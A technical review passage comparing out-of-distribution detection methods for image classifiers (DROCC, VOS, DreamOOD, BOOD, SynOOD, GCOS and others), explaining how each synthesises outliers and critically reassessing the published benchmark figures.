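As an example of the projection, let $x = (1, 2)$, $r = 2$ and $\gamma = 2$, so that $h$ must have a length between 2 and 4. Suppose the noise is $h = (1.2, 0.5)$ and a gradient step adds 0.4 to its second coordinate, which gives $(1.2, 0.9)$. This vector has length 1.5, so the projection multiplies it by 2/1.5 and returns $(1.6, 1.2)$, with length 2. The negative is $x + h = (2.6, 3.2)$. If the step had ended at $(3, 4)$, with length 5, the projection would have shrunk it to $(2.4, 3.2)$, with length 4. The projection leaves a vector such as $(1.8, 2.4)$, with length 3,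 unchanged.

Step 3 looks for points that the network scores as normal, and these will often lie back towards the ID data, so the gradient itself does not push the image outwards. The lower limit $r$ keeps the search from returning to the ID data. The result is roughly the point in the shell that the current detector is most likely to wrongly score as normal.

Goyal and colleagues first define the shell more strictly, requiring a negative to be at least $r$ away from every training point. Checking each candidate against the whole training set would take a lot of computation, so the algorithm enforces the distance only from the image where the search started. A negative made from one cat image could therefore be within $r$ of another cat image. They report that this did not happen in practice, and they recommend a reduced weight $\mu$ as a safeguard. However, they used no reduction ($\mu =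 1$) for four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

### The surface and the radius

The method assumes that normal data lie on a low-dimensional, locally linear surface, and that the training set samples this surface well enough for every part of it to have a training image nearby. Low-dimensional means that normal images differ from one another in only a few ways, such as the angle of the head. Locally linear means that the surface is nearly flat over short distances, so straight-line distance is a fair measure there.

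Under this assumption, a random step nearly always leaves the surface. Suppose images of a handwritten digit have 784 pixels and form an 8-dimensional surface. On average, about 1% of a random step's squared length lies along the surface, so a step of length 10 moves the image about 1 unit along the surface and 9.95 units away from it.

The radius $r$ determines how far the normal region may extend from the training data. If $r$ is too large, the detector lets outliers through, and if it is too small, the negatives mix with normal data. The one-dimensional detectors with training outliers at 8 and at 1 failed in these same two ways, respectively. Goyal and colleagues found that when the radius is too small, the network overfits or is hard to train, and in the extreme case no boundary separates the two groups and training does not converge.

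For inputs with $d$ standardised values, Goyal and colleagues suggest a radius around $\sqrt{d}/2$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the suggested radius is about 28, but they settled on radii of 8 for airplanes and automobiles, 28 for cats and 40 for birds. Without real outliers to test on, a user would have no obvious way to choose a radius within this fivefold range.

One of their own experiments breaks the assumption. They placed data along a sine wave in two coordinates and added eight coordinates of pure noise. Straight-line distance counts the noise as much as the wave, which forced them to use a radius of $\sqrt{10}$, and the resulting boundary no longer followed the wave. (An extension of DROCC that uses real negatives learns to ignore such coordinates.)

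### What DROCC achieved

In the main image experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained a small network on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and tested it on all ten, counting the other nine as outliers. They set $\gamma$ to 1 for images, which reduces the shell to a sphere, so every $h$ ends with length exactly $r$. The table gives AUROC in per cent for three of the classes and averages over all ten, calculated from the published figures.

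| Detector | Airplane | Cat | Deer | Average of ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 69.0 | 51.3 | 76.7 | 59.5 |
| Deep SVDD | 61.7 | 59.1 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| DROCC with random negatives | 79.7 | 67.3 | 56.1 | 69.3 |
| DROCC | 81.7 | 67.1 | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| GEOM | 74.7 | 72.4 | 87.8 | 86.0 |

DROCC beat Deep SVDD on every class. For the third row, Goyal and colleagues skipped the gradient search and drew negatives at random from the allowed region. Random negatives account for about half of the improvement over Deep SVDD and the search for the rest, though the search made almost no difference for cats, frogs and ships.

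The second half is puzzling given the published settings. The step size $\eta$ was 0.001 for nine of the ten classes, so a thousand steps move $h$ by at most 1, while the radii ranged from 8 to 40. Unless the search ran for thousands of steps, each negative ended close to its random starting direction.

GEOM, Golan and El-Yaniv's 2018 method, trains a network to recognise which flip, shift or rotation has been applied to a normal image, and treats failure to recognise it as a sign of an outlier. It did better than DROCC on nine of the ten classes. Goyal and colleagues object that GEOM needs normal images that all have the same orientation. When they added flips and rotations of up to 30 degrees to the data, GEOM's average fell to 69.1% and DROCC's only to 71.6%. The case for DROCC in 2020 was thus that it applied more generally, because it could be used without knowing which transformations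 suit the data. On ten ImageNet classes, it averaged 72.8% against 63.3% for Deep SVDD. For detecting irregular heartbeats from tabular measurements, it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.54 to 0.69.

The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from a test input to the closest training input. On the plain sine wave, where DROCC's assumption holds exactly, the outliers lay on copies of the wave shifted up or down by 0.2. The nearest-neighbour detector reached an AUROC of 100% there, against 96.8% for DROCC and 65.9% for Deep SVDD. On photographs it averaged 59.5%, little better than chance, yet DROCC uses this same distance to decide where to place its negatives.

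### Whether a perturbed image is still in-distribution

DROCC labels an altered image anomalous based on the size of the alteration, regardless of what the image shows. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, instead define the ID boundary so that a perturbation can't move an image across it without changing the image's meaning. Under this definition, a cat image with faint noise is still ID, and a detector trained to reject it has learned to make an error. They therefore train their method, ALOE, on perturbed ID images with the original class labels.

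They also tested how detectors treat such images. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and used ten steps of PGD to try to make them choose a wrong class, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, or one grey level in an ordinary image file. Nine detectors then scored the attacked images, each with its threshold set to accept 95% of clean ID images. The detectors rejected 4% to 13% of the attacked images on CIFAR-10 and 0.06% to 8% on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples of this size are closer to ID than to OOD data.

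Each detector rejects 5% of clean images, so these figures should be compared with that rate. Most detectors rejected attacked images at a rate little or no higher than 5%, and some rejected fewer attacked images than clean ones. MSP on CIFAR-100 rejected only 0.06% of attacked images, so nearly all of them received more confident predictions than the least confident 5% of clean images. One would expect this if the attack moves an image across a class boundary and deep into the region of another class.

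The test shows whether these detectors classify the attacked images as ID, but it cannot establish whether the images are ID, because a detector's acceptance is weak evidence of that. The same kinds of detector accept a large share of CIFAR-100 images as CIFAR-10 data, even though the two datasets have different classes.

In another experiment in the same paper, Chen and colleagues aimed perturbations of the same size, 1/255, at the detectors, lowering the confidence on ID images and raising it on outliers. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure, the FPR95 rose from 4.5% to 99.99%, averaged over six sets of outliers. If the detector's output determined whether an image is ID, changing a cat image by one grey level would leave it ID when the change targeted the classifier but could make it OOD when the change targeted the detector. The claim that these images are ID therefore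 rests on the definition, and the detector results add little support.

### The case for a separate outlier class

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, treated perturbed images as outliers and found that a network can learn to recognise them. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and computed adversarial examples from its training images. They then trained a new network with an eleventh class for these examples, which made up a third of each batch, and attacked it with new adversarial examples made from test images.

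With FGSM and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the network put 99.78% of the attacked digits in the outlier class. It also detected 83.76% of examples from JSMA, an attack that makes large changes to only a few pixels. The training lowered accuracy on clean digits from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

The network's ability to detect adversarial examples was rather specific to the attack used in training. After training on FGSM examples alone, it caught only 9.63% of JSMA examples and misclassified the rest. When trained on JSMA examples, however, it caught 96.6% of FGSM examples at $\varepsilon = 0.275$. Grosse and colleagues add that later work defeated their method with stronger, optimisation-based attacks.

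They also compared whole sets of images with a two-sample test, which checks whether two collections could have come from the same distribution. With fifty FGSM examples, the test could reliably distinguish them from the training digits. But a measurable difference from the training data is weak evidence that something is an outlier. On the distance measure used in the test, mirrored digits scored 0.306, FGSM examples with $\varepsilon = 0.07$ scored 0.281, and ordinary test digits scored 0.105.

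### How both views can hold

Chen and colleagues ask whether an image still shows a member of a known class, whereas Grosse and colleagues ask whether images like it occur in the training data. A perturbed digit can meet the first condition but not the second. Grosse and colleagues say that an adversarial example made from a 3 still belongs to the true distribution of 3s but does not follow the distribution the classifier learned from its training set.

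The two groups also used perturbations of very different sizes. Grosse and colleagues' $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 is 51 times the 1/255 that Chen and colleagues used, and it is plainly visible on a black background. Grosse and colleagues also tested the effect of size on a single network with an outlier class, using FGSM examples computed on a separate network. The network put all of the examples in the outlier class at $\varepsilon = 0.275$, but only 56% at 0.1, where it classified 43% as the original digit. So when the changes are small, even a network trained to treat perturbed digits as outliers often gives the answer that Chen and colleagues consider correct.

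The size of a change also depends on how it is measured. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ changes each of the 784 pixels by at most 0.2, so the whole change has a Euclidean length of at most 5.6. JSMA changed about 20 pixels on average. Even if each of them went from black to white, the length would be only 4.5, although the largest change to a single pixel would be five times as great as with FGSM. DROCC's projection uses Euclidean length, so it would treat the two changes as nearly equal in size, but the network trained on FGSM examples evidently responded to them differently.

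DROCC's radius of 28 for cats, spread over 3,072 values, changes each value by about half a standard deviation. CIFAR-10 pixels have a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of their range, so the typical change is around 32 grey levels, compared with one level in Chen and colleagues' test. A person would see heavy grain, but would probably still see a cat.

Many of DROCC's negatives are therefore mislabelled under Chen and colleagues' definition. The labels can still be useful, because they force the network to learn what normal images have in common, and the benchmark contains no grainy images of cats for the detector to reject wrongly. A system that receives pictures from a poor camera would get such images, and the detector could wrongly reject them.

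Salehi and colleagues note that perturbations in anomaly and novelty detection need not be imperceptible, unlike those in attacks on classifiers, and that visible ones sometimes improve detection more. A visible change helps when the altered image is meant to count as an outlier, because a larger change is more likely to remove what made the image in-distribution.

### Earlier attempts to generate boundary samples

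Before DROCC, researchers tried to train a second network to produce outliers near the ID boundary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator $G$ turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator $D$ learns to tell them from real ones. Lee and colleagues added a term that involves the classifier:

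$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\text{KL}\big(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P_\theta(y|x)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\log(1 - D(x))\big].$$

The KL term measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from uniform, so the generator lowers it by producing images for which those probabilities are closer to uniform. The other two terms are the usual GAN loss, which favours images that resemble the ID data. Together, the three terms should lead the generator to produce images near the edge of the ID data. The classifier trains at the same time, learning to give uniform probabilities to the generated images.

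With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the share of LSUN indoor and outdoor scenes that the detector caught rose from 14.0% to 39.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and from 46.3% to 98.9% for one trained on house numbers. These figures are somewhat generous, because Lee and colleagues tuned the training settings on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset. Even with that tuning, the CIFAR-10 detector missed 61% of the scenes, which are far-OOD. Unsuitable real outliers gave a worse result. When Lee and colleagues used house numbers as the training outliers for CIFAR-10, the share of scenes caught fell to 10.5%.

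*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) found a flaw in the evidence that the generator covers the whole boundary. Lee and colleagues had shown this in a toy example, but their classifier had already trained on outliers close to the ID data, so the generator only had to rediscover them. When the classifier and the GAN trained together from scratch, the generated points were close to the ID data but covered only part of its boundary.

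The same research group then proposed a replacement in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019). They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. For MNIST the code had 8 numbers, so the reconstructions form an 8-dimensional surface. The decoder's derivatives give the 8 directions that run along this surface at any given image, and the remaining 776 directions are perpendicular to it. They made some outliers by moving training images a distance of 0.1 to 1 in a random perpendicular direction. They made others on the surface itself by decoding codes at the edge of the region containing 95% of the training data.

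The perpendicular steps mostly changed the background, while the outliers on the surface had different shapes. This also matters for DROCC, because a random step is almost entirely perpendicular to the surface. Perpendicular outliers can teach a detector to reject unnatural pixel patterns, but they may not teach it to reject clean images with a different shape, such as an unfamiliar digit or a pickup truck.

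The classifier trained on both sets of outliers, with an extra class for them. The FPR95 figures, in per cent, compare it with an unmodified classifier and with Lee and colleagues' method:

| ID data | OOD data | Plain softmax | Lee and colleagues | Vernekar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–9 | Handwritten letters | 28.0 | 31.0 | 1.6 |
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 23.0 |
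| Five kinds of clothing | Five other kinds | 73.5 | 55.8 | 19.7 |

The new method detected letters almost perfectly and greatly improved detection of unfamiliar clothing. On unfamiliar digits, probably the closest of the three to the in-distribution data, it did worse than a classifier with no outlier training. All these images are small and greyscale, and Vernekar and colleagues left colour photographs to future work.

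In *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues later judged that both generative methods suit only small toy datasets and that training a classifier jointly with a GAN reduces the classifier's accuracy, though Lee and colleagues had reported no such harm. Pei and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and apply FGSM to its features instead of the input pixels.

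## Crossing the boundary in feature space and generating images

A classifier computes its logits from features, the few hundred numbers in the preceding layer. Features describe an image more compactly than pixels do. Moving them far enough should change what they describe, whereas even a heavy change to the pixels of a cat photograph usually leaves a visible cat. A generative model can decode the moved features into an image, so people can see the resulting outlier. A detector can also train on the moved features directly.

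Pei and colleagues train on features alone, in a method they call boundary aware learning. Their GAN imitates the features of a given class $c$, and its discriminator $D(f,c)$ estimates the probability that $f$ is a real feature from that class. To make a hard outlier, they apply an FGSM step to a generated feature, which lowers the discriminator's score:

$$\tilde f = f - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_f D(f,c)\big).$$

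The method also draws easy outliers at random from the full range of feature values in a batch. At test time, it multiplies the classifier's confidence by the discriminator's output.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on Tiny ImageNet, the FPR95 was 41.1% with MSP and 17.9% with the ordinary GAN loss alone. Training the discriminator to also reject real features with the wrong class lowered it to 9.3%. Adding the easy and hard outliers to the loss lowered it to 5.0%, but they were added together, so the experiment does not show how much the FGSM step contributes.

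### Sampling unlikely features

Outliers can also come from random sampling, as in Mirzaei and Mathis's AROS, which keeps unlikely points from Gaussians fitted to the ID features. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used this approach earlier, with a separate mean for each class and a shared covariance matrix. It draws 10,000 random points per class and keeps the least likely one as a "virtual outlier". An extra loss then trains the network to give virtual outliers higher energy than ID features.

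The virtual outlier, the least likely of 10,000 points, is not much farther from its class mean than a typical image. One network commonly used for CIFAR-10 has 128 features. If these were exactly Gaussian, a typical image would lie about 11.3 standard deviations from its class mean, because small deviations in 128 directions add up, and the virtual outlier would lie at about 14.1.

On six far-OOD test sets, VOS cut the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier's energy score from 33.01% to 24.87%. Real outliers helped far more, as outlier exposure had reached 8.53% in Liu and colleagues' tests. The gap was smaller for an object-detection network, where VOS had an AUROC of 88.70% and outlier exposure 90.18%. Du and colleagues also tried adding noise to that network's ID features, training the noise to push them away from the ID data. The AUROC was only 66.67%, so optimised outliers can be much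 worse than random ones.

Pei and colleagues object that real features do not follow Gaussian distributions. In their own comparison, the choice of distribution mattered mainly in low dimensions. With two features, drawing the easy outliers uniformly instead of from a Gaussian raised the AUROC from 94.3% to 96.5%, but with 512 features both versions reached 98.1%.

NPOS, a 2023 method by Tao and colleagues, does not make the Gaussian assumption. It measures the distance from each ID feature to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and treats the most isolated features as the edge of the ID data. It then draws random points around such a feature and keeps the one with the largest distance to its $k$-th nearest ID feature.

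*Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses this sampling to generate images. Its method, DreamOOD, uses Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into an image matching a text prompt by removing the noise step by step. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, converts the words of the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers. DreamOOD trains an image encoder so that its features align with the embeddings of the class names. A sampled feature can then replace a class name's embedding in the prompt, so nobody has to describe the outlier in words.

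Prompting with the names of unfamiliar classes is simpler than DreamOOD, but it worked less well when Du and colleagues tested it. With 100 ImageNet classes as ID data (ImageNet-100) and the names of 900 other ImageNet classes as prompts, the AUROC was 87.84%, against 92.02% for DreamOOD. The named classes are OOD, but many probably lie too far from the ID data to be useful.

### How BOOD makes its outliers

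Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, keep DreamOOD's encoder and image generator but replace the random sampling with adversarial perturbation. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Train the image encoder so that each feature $z$, scaled to length 1, aligns with the text embedding $\Gamma(y)$ of its class name. With $t$ as a temperature, the loss is
$$\ell(z,y) = -\log\frac{e^{\Gamma(y)^\top z/t}}{\sum_j e^{\Gamma(y_j)^\top z/t}}.$$
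2. Perturb each ID feature until the predicted class changes, and count the steps, up to a limit of 100:
$$z^{(k+1)} = z^{(k)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_z\,\ell(z^{(k)}, y)\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.015.$$
3. Keep the 5% of features that need the fewest steps.
4. Push these features across the class boundary with the same update, then continue for $c$ more steps. The best value of $c$ was 2.
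5. Put each resulting feature into the prompt in place of the class name and generate images with Stable Diffusion.
6. Train a classifier on the ID images with the usual loss, plus a loss that separates the energies of ID and generated images.

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so 2,500 features survive the selection. The method generates 100,000 images in all, about 40 from each feature.

The update resembles PGD without the projection, so only the stopping rule limits the total change. A feature has 768 values, so one step has a length of about 0.42. If the features still have length 1 at this stage, the two extra steps can move a feature by 0.83, nearly its own length. Liao and colleagues prefer a small $\alpha$ because it separates near features from distant ones more finely and keeps the path closer to the right direction.

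They also tried every $c$ from 0 to 5. They suggest that too few extra steps may leave the outlier too close to the ID data, while too many may move it back into an ID region.

### Where BOOD improves on DreamOOD

On CIFAR-100, BOOD reduced average FPR95 from DreamOOD's 40.31% to 10.67% and raised AUROC from 90.15% to 97.42%. On ImageNet-100, FPR95 fell only from 38.76% to 35.37%, and AUROC rose from 92.02% to 92.44%. An appendix adds two near-OOD test sets, NINCO and SSB-hard, which contain classes that ImageNet-100 lacks. The table gives all figures as percentages.

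| ID data | OOD test set | FPR95, DreamOOD | FPR95, BOOD | AUROC, DreamOOD | AUROC, BOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 58.75 | 5.42 | 87.01 | 98.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 70.85 | 40.55 | 79.94 | 90.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 24.25 | 2.06 | 95.23 | 99.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN | 1.10 | 0.22 | 99.73 | 99.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 46.60 | 5.10 | 88.82 | 98.74 |
| ImageNet-100 | iNaturalist | 24.10 | 18.33 | 96.10 | 96.74 |
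| ImageNet-100 | Places | 39.87 | 33.33 | 93.11 | 94.08 |
| ImageNet-100 | SUN | 36.88 | 37.92 | 93.31 | 93.52 |
| ImageNet-100 | Textures | 53.99 | 51.88 | 85.56 | 85.41 |
| ImageNet-100 | NINCO (near) | 57.08 | 54.37 | 89.51 | 89.82 |
| ImageNet-100 | SSB-hard (near) | 77.29 | 75.48 | 74.77 | 80.82 |

The large gains are all on CIFAR-100, where every test set (house numbers, scenes and textures) is far-OOD. These sets don't include CIFAR-10, the usual near-OOD test for a CIFAR-100 classifier. On the two near-OOD test sets, the average FPR95 fell only from 67.19% to 64.93%, so the detector still accepts nearly two thirds of the outliers. The best near-OOD result is a six-point rise in AUROC on SSB-hard, where the FPR95 barely changed.

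BOOD is not the best method on every far set either. On ImageNet-100, NPOS accepted 8.98% of the textures while BOOD accepted 51.88%, though NPOS did worse than BOOD on the other three sets.

Most of BOOD's advantage on CIFAR-100 seems to come from choosing the right features rather than from the gradient. When Liao and colleagues pushed randomly chosen features across the class boundary, the average FPR95 was 44.26%, slightly worse than DreamOOD's. Choosing the features nearest the boundary lowered it to 10.67%. Replacing the gradient with Gaussian noise gave 18.99%, and moving features away from their class centres gave 40.51%. If the noise version used the same selected features, the gradient lowers FPR95 by about 8 points and the selection by about 34.

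### A class boundary is not the ID boundary

BOOD stops counting perturbation steps when the classifier's prediction changes, and the new prediction is always another ID class. A bus feature that crosses into the "streetcar" region may therefore decode into an ordinary image of a streetcar, which is ID for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Training would then label an ID image as an outlier.

Liao and colleagues cite *POEM* to support their choice of boundary, but the outliers in *POEM* are real images near the ID boundary, so its results provide little evidence about points between two known classes.

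The gradient of the alignment loss shows where the perturbation leads:

$$\nabla_z\,\ell = \frac{1}{t}\Big(\sum_j p_j\,\Gamma(y_j) - \Gamma(y)\Big),$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. The sum is an average of the class embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If the classifier gives a bus 55% for "bus" and 45% for "streetcar", the gradient points straight from the embedding of "bus" to that of "streetcar". Further steps raise the probability of "streetcar", and the loss contains nothing that would steer the feature away from known classes. (Taking the sign of each coordinate changes the direction somewhat, but a small step still raises the loss.)

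The temperature may reduce this problem. BOOD sets $t$ to 1, and its classifier compares features and embeddings by cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1. If those similarities go into the loss unchanged, a feature that matches its own class perfectly and has zero similarity to the other 99 gets a probability of only 2.7% for its class. The weighted average then lies near the middle of all hundred classes, and the perturbation moves the feature there instead of towards a single other class. A point in that region is less likely to decode into a clear example of a known class.

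One DreamOOD experiment comes close to testing the objection. Du and colleagues averaged the text embeddings of two ID classes and decoded the result into images. If the two embeddings have equal length, their midpoint gives both classes the same score, as any point on the boundary between them does. They report that such images can easily still be ID. Training on them still gave an AUROC of 90.82% on ImageNet-100, compared with 89.46% for the energy score without outliers. A detector can evidently benefit from outliers that include some mislabelled ID images, at least on far-OOD tests.

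This tolerance has a limit. When Liao and colleagues decoded the selected features without perturbing them and labelled the images as outliers, the AUROC fell to 7.83%. The detector had learned to separate ID from OOD data in the wrong direction, and reversing its score would have given 92.17%. This result also supports BOOD, because the full method should have failed in a similar way if most of its perturbed features decoded into ordinary members of known classes.

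BOOD's outliers therefore probably include some images of known classes, but not enough to spoil the training. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the images turn into other classes or leave the distribution as $c$ grows, and that misclassified features can lead to poor outliers. They show sample images but do not count how many of the generated images depict a CIFAR-100 class, which would be the most direct check.

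This objection applies less to boundary aware learning because its discriminator evaluates a feature together with a class. If the FGSM step turns a cat feature into a dog feature but the label remains "cat", the pair is still a valid negative.

### Repainting an image until it is out-of-distribution

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents SynOOD, which takes its gradient from an OOD score and so does not need to cross a class boundary. SynOOD starts with a whole ID image, such as a photograph of a panda. A language model that accepts images lists everything in the photograph except the main object, for example bamboo, a leaf and a railing. These words become the prompt for a diffusion model that repaints the photograph.

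The diffusion model first mixes the encoded photograph $z_{\text{in}}$ with noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,z_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_T$ sets how much of the original survives. It then removes the noise in line with the prompt. A separate ImageNet classifier computes the energy of the new picture, and the gradient of that energy adjusts $\epsilon$ for another attempt. Computing the gradient through every denoising step would be expensive, so Li and colleagues replace that part of the calculation with a constant. They repeat the adjustment three times.

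The published loss is

$$m_{\text{out}} - \tau\log\sum_i e^{g_i(x)/\tau},$$

with $g_i$ for the classifier's logits and $\tau$ for a temperature. For $\tau = 1$ this is the energy plus a constant. The update lowers the loss, which would make the picture look more ID, but Li and colleagues describe a gradual move away from the original subject. One of the signs may be a misprint. Either way, the threshold $m_{\text{out}}$ drops out of the gradient, so the loss does not stop the search at the ID boundary.

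SynOOD's examples include lipsticks turned into flowers in the same setting and a cheeseburger separated into its ingredients, which some people might still call a cheeseburger. The flowers are plausible outliers for the class "lipstick", but ImageNet also has a class for daisies. The language model leaves out only the photograph's main object, not the other 999 classes, so SynOOD can also label a known class as OOD.

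The pictures serve to fine-tune CLIP. An earlier detector, NegLabel, compares an image with the ImageNet class names $\mathcal{Y}$ and with about 11,000 other words $\mathcal{Y}^-$, called negative labels, and scores it by

$$S(x) = \frac{\text{sim}(x,\mathcal{Y})}{\text{sim}(x,\mathcal{Y}) + \text{sim}(x,\mathcal{Y}^-)}.$$

SynOOD pairs each generated image with a negative label. It then trains a small layer on top of CLIP's image encoder and separately adjusts the embeddings of about half the negative labels to fit the images.

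With ImageNet as the ID data, this reduced NegLabel's average FPR95 on four far-OOD sets (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures) from 25.40% to 14.27% and raised its AUROC from 94.21% to 97.01%. Nearly all of the gain came from Places and Textures. On the near-OOD sets of the OpenOOD benchmark, FPR95 fell only from 74.74% to 71.68%, and AUROC rose from 75.47% to 77.55%. Four detectors without synthetic outliers had higher near-OOD AUROCs, between 78.97% and 82.16%. Li and colleagues point out that these detectors trained on all of ImageNet, over 1.2 million images, while SynOOD used 50,000.

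Pictures generated directly from negative labels gave an average FPR95 of 21.93% on the far-OOD sets, compared with 14.27% for the repainted pictures. Unlike the directly generated pictures, the repainted ones start from an ID photograph and use the energy gradient. No version repainted photographs without the gradient, so it is unclear which of the two differences helped.

### Placing outliers by geometry

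In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) return to feature space and place outliers without images or adversarial gradients. They observe that some VOS outliers fall between classes, where the class boundary lies. Their method, GCOS, finds directions in which a class's features hardly vary and moves outwards along them.

For each class, GCOS uses principal component analysis to find the directions that account for at least 90% of the variance, and sets them aside. It then moves from the class mean $\mu$ along one of the remaining directions, $v$, to $z = \mu + \alpha v$. It chooses $\alpha$ using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations along each direction. A binary search finds the values of $\alpha$ at which this distance equals the 95th and 99th percentiles for held-out ID images, and GCOS picks a random $\alpha$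 between them to produce the outlier. A loss on the energies then separates the outliers from the ID features.

If the 128 features in the earlier example were Gaussian, this would put the outlier 12.5 to 13.0 standard deviations from the class mean. VOS's outlier was slightly farther out, at 14.1, but its deviation was spread over all 128 directions. GCOS can put the whole deviation into a single direction, where an ordinary image rarely deviates by more than 3 standard deviations. A network that uses that direction can then easily recognise the outlier, and training encourages the network to use it.

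*VMF-GOS* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) places outliers on a ring around each class. It scales all features to length 1, so that only direction matters, and uses the cosine $s$ between a feature and its class centre. When a class is tightly clustered, $\xi = 2\kappa(1-s)$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $d-1$ degrees of freedom, where $\kappa$ measures how tightly the class is clustered and $d$ is the number of dimensions. It chooses outliers whose $\xi$ is two to three standard deviations above the mean. With $d = 129$ and $\kappa = 500$, a typical image lies about 29° from its class centre and the outliers lie between 33° and 35°.

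Every class gets the same number of outliers, which should help when some classes have few training images. Peng and colleagues report that on such unbalanced versions of CIFAR, their method beat detectors trained with real outliers.

Karzanov and Detyniecki tested GCOS mainly on what they consider near-OOD data. For example, they trained the dog classifier on golden retrievers and tested whether it rejected Labradors. The table gives AUROC in per cent and includes NCIS, a 2024 successor to DreamOOD that models the shape of each class more flexibly.

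| ID data | OOD data | VOS | DreamOOD | NCIS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dog breeds | Five other breeds | 99.25 | 79.00 | 99.35 | 99.55 | 97.39 |
| Diabetic eye disease | Other eye diseases | 70.52 | 73.35 | 75.29 | 79.23 | 76.60 |
| Intact industrial parts | Damaged parts | 80.37 | 94.69 | 96.50 | 95.61 | 98.71 |
| Coloured digits | Same digits, other colours | 94.71 | 96.00 | 96.72 | 99.50 | 92.90 |

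In the main results, GCOS has the highest average at 93.47%, compared with 91.97% for NCIS and 86.21% for VOS. Over the five repeated runs, GCOS averages 91.40%, slightly below NCIS. Its FPR95 for the dogs was 0% in the main result but averaged 24% over the five runs. The main result for eye disease is nearly five standard deviations above the repeated runs, and the main result for industrial parts is more than ten below, so the two sets of experiments probably used different settings. This makes the lead over NCIS uncertain, though GCOS still beats VOS on average.

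The coloured digits are also an odd test of near-OOD detection, because a 3 in an unfamiliar colour is still a 3. A detector that rejects it is responding to a change of style rather than a new class.

The CIFAR results are less favourable to GCOS. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, GCOS had an AUROC of 82.48% and an FPR95 of 72.5%, while Gaussian outliers in the style of VOS gave 87.08% and 49.0%. With the datasets swapped, GCOS also had the lower AUROC, at 72.53% against 76.47%. The Gaussian outliers' 87.08% on CIFAR-10 was no better than the 87.77% that Salehi and colleagues measured for plain MSP, although their networks may differ.

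## Pulling known outliers inwards

Methods that start from known outliers alter an outlier until the detector scores it as more like ID data, keep its "outlier" label and train the detector to reject it. The label stays correct because the alteration is too small to change what the image shows. For example, a photograph of a clock still shows a clock after every pixel changes by up to 13 grey levels, and CIFAR-10 has no class for clocks. A photograph of a cat altered in the same way would still show a cat, which is a CIFAR-10 class, so the label "outlier" would be wrong.

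The search also needs fewer restrictions than DROCC's. It is meant to move outliers towards the ID data, so an upper limit on the change to each outlier is usually enough.

The label can still be wrong if the starting image was never an outlier. A random collection of web photographs probably contains some trucks, and pulling one of them inwards trains a CIFAR-10 detector to reject an even more typical truck. If the starting image is a genuine outlier, the gradient may lower its energy by adding a pattern that exploits the network without making the image look more like a truck. The label is then correct, but training on the image may teach the network little about pickup trucks.

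### Low confidence around noise

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) introduced an early version of the idea, with random noise as the known outliers. The paper was concerned with inputs very far from the training data. Most image networks apply the ReLU function, $\max(0,t)$, between layers, which makes the logits piecewise linear in the input. Along a straight line away from the origin, the network eventually stays within one linear piece, where the gap between the two largest logits normally grows with distance. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Hein and colleagues proved that under a mild condition the confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction.

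Pixel values have limits, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Even so, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 82.5% on noise images. Hein and colleagues made half of this noise by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing pixel values at random, then blurred all of it. Their simpler remedy, CEDA, fills half of each training batch with noise and penalises the highest class probability on it. The stronger one, ACET, replaces each noise image $Z$ with the worst image nearby. Its loss for the noise is

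$$\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \max_l \log p_l(u)\Big],$$

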